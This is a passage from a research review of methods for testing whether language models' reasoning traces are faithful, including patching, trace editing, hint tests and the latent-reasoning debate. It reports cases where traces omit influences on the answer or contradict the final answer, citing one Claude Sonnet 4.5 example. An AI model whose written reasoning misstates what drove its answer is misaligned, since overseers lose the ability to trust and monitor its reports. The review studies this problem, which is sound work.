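A probe trained to distinguish thinking on from thinking off would have the same problem. It could succeed just by detecting the mode tokens, even on a question that needs no reasoning.

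Better evidence of silent reasoning would start with new questions that require at least two steps, answered without any written working. Suppose a model correctly names the river that flows through the capital of France. It may have found Paris internally and then the Seine, or it may just associate France with the Seine. If a researcher patches the model by replacing its internal state for Paris with the one for London, and the answer becomes the Thames, the model probably used the intermediate step. The patch has to change a state that differs between the two runs, which the patches in the IFEval experiment apparently did not do.

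### "The direct answer was right, so the trace was unfaithful"

A trace is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. A correct answer with thinking off shows that the model can reach that answer without a trace. The model may still use the trace when thinking is on, so this result alone doesn't show that the trace is unfaithful.

Suppose a model with thinking off recalls directly that 17 × 24 is 408. With thinking on, it instead writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them. Both runs give 408, but the second may have depended entirely on its written steps.

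The researcher has to test the thinking run, for example by changing 68 to 78 in the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model answers 418, it used the altered line. If it answers 408, it may have ignored the line or noticed the mistake, so a single 408 proves little. The researcher has to test many questions and compare the edits with harmless rewordings, for the same reasons as in the trace substitutions described earlier.

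Even when a model's answer depends on its trace, the trace may not be fully faithful, because it can leave out something else that influenced the answer. To test for omissions, a researcher can add a hint to the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the trace mentions it.

A trace can also contain a sound objection while the answer goes against it. In the experiments on impossible statistics, Pradhan and Goley found that traces that questioned a statistic often still endorsed its source. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a confidence interval suspiciously narrow but still gave significant weight to the analyst who reported it.

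### Whether reasoning is mainly latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that a model's reasoning happens mainly in its hidden states and that the written trace is only a partial view of it. The paper compares this view with two alternatives, one in which the written text itself carries the reasoning and one in which most gains come from extra computation in any form. Turning thinking on adds both text and computation, so a higher score fits both alternatives. It also fits the latent view if the extra tokens give the hidden states more time to develop.

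The case for the latent view rests on other experiments. In some, probes recovered correct information from hidden states when the model's output was wrong or misleading. In others, hidden states indicated whether an answer would be correct before the model had written the relevant reasoning. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers improved accuracy by changing a few internal features, without asking for written reasoning. Wang acknowledges that not all of these experiments matched the amount of computation, and presents the latent view as a default assumption that may fail on particular tasks.

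The strongest reply is that written tokens allow computation that the hidden states of a single step can't carry out. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent operations before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to continue through the tokens it writes, as in the account of traces as stored state. Wang accepts that written reasoning extends the number of serial steps, and that text can carry the reasoning when the task makes the answer depend on it, as when a separate program executes the written steps.

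The evidence for early answers also seems weaker on harder problems. Ri and colleagues cite two studies in which the first hidden states often revealed the final answer to easy questions, but much less reliably to hard ones. If the answer isn't detectable at the start, the trace has more opportunity to produce it. This fits Qwen3-8B's loss of nearly 44 points on competition mathematics with thinking off, though that loss could also come from having less computation.

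Interventions on hidden states have a similar limitation if the model then writes a trace. Changing an internal feature may change the written steps, which may then change the answer. To separate the effects of the hidden states from those of the text, a researcher would have to change the hidden states while keeping the text fixed, and also change the meaning of a written step while keeping the amount of computation equal. Wang says the latent view would lose support if changes to the text repeatedly had stronger effects than matched changes to hidden states, or if extra computation alone recovered the gains.

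In hybrid models, latent and written reasoning are parts of one process. Hidden states determine which token the model is likely to write next, and written tokens carry results into later steps. The written trace probably matters more for a long calculation than for a question the model can answer from memory.

### Designs for stronger claims

| Claim | Design it requires |
|---|---|
| Turning thinking on changes the results | Same weights, official switch, matched settings and a paired analysis |
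| The trace's content causes the change | Replacement of the trace with filler and with other relevant reasoning, at equal length |
| The trace has no effect on the answers | Changes to the trace, with enough cases to rule out a meaningful effect |
| The model decides before it starts to think | Early prediction with controls for the prompt and dataset, then changes to the later reasoning |
| Thinking makes the model worse at recognising harmful requests | Harmful and harmless prompts in both modes, judged on the final answers alone |
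| The model reasons without writing anything | Answers with no visible working to new multi-step questions, plus patching of an intermediate result |
| A trace is faithful | Changes to its steps during the thinking run, plus tests for influences it leaves out |
| The mode signal changes the hidden states | The same fixed text after both prompts |
| Reasoning training makes a model less safe | Separate training runs from one base model, with matched safety data |
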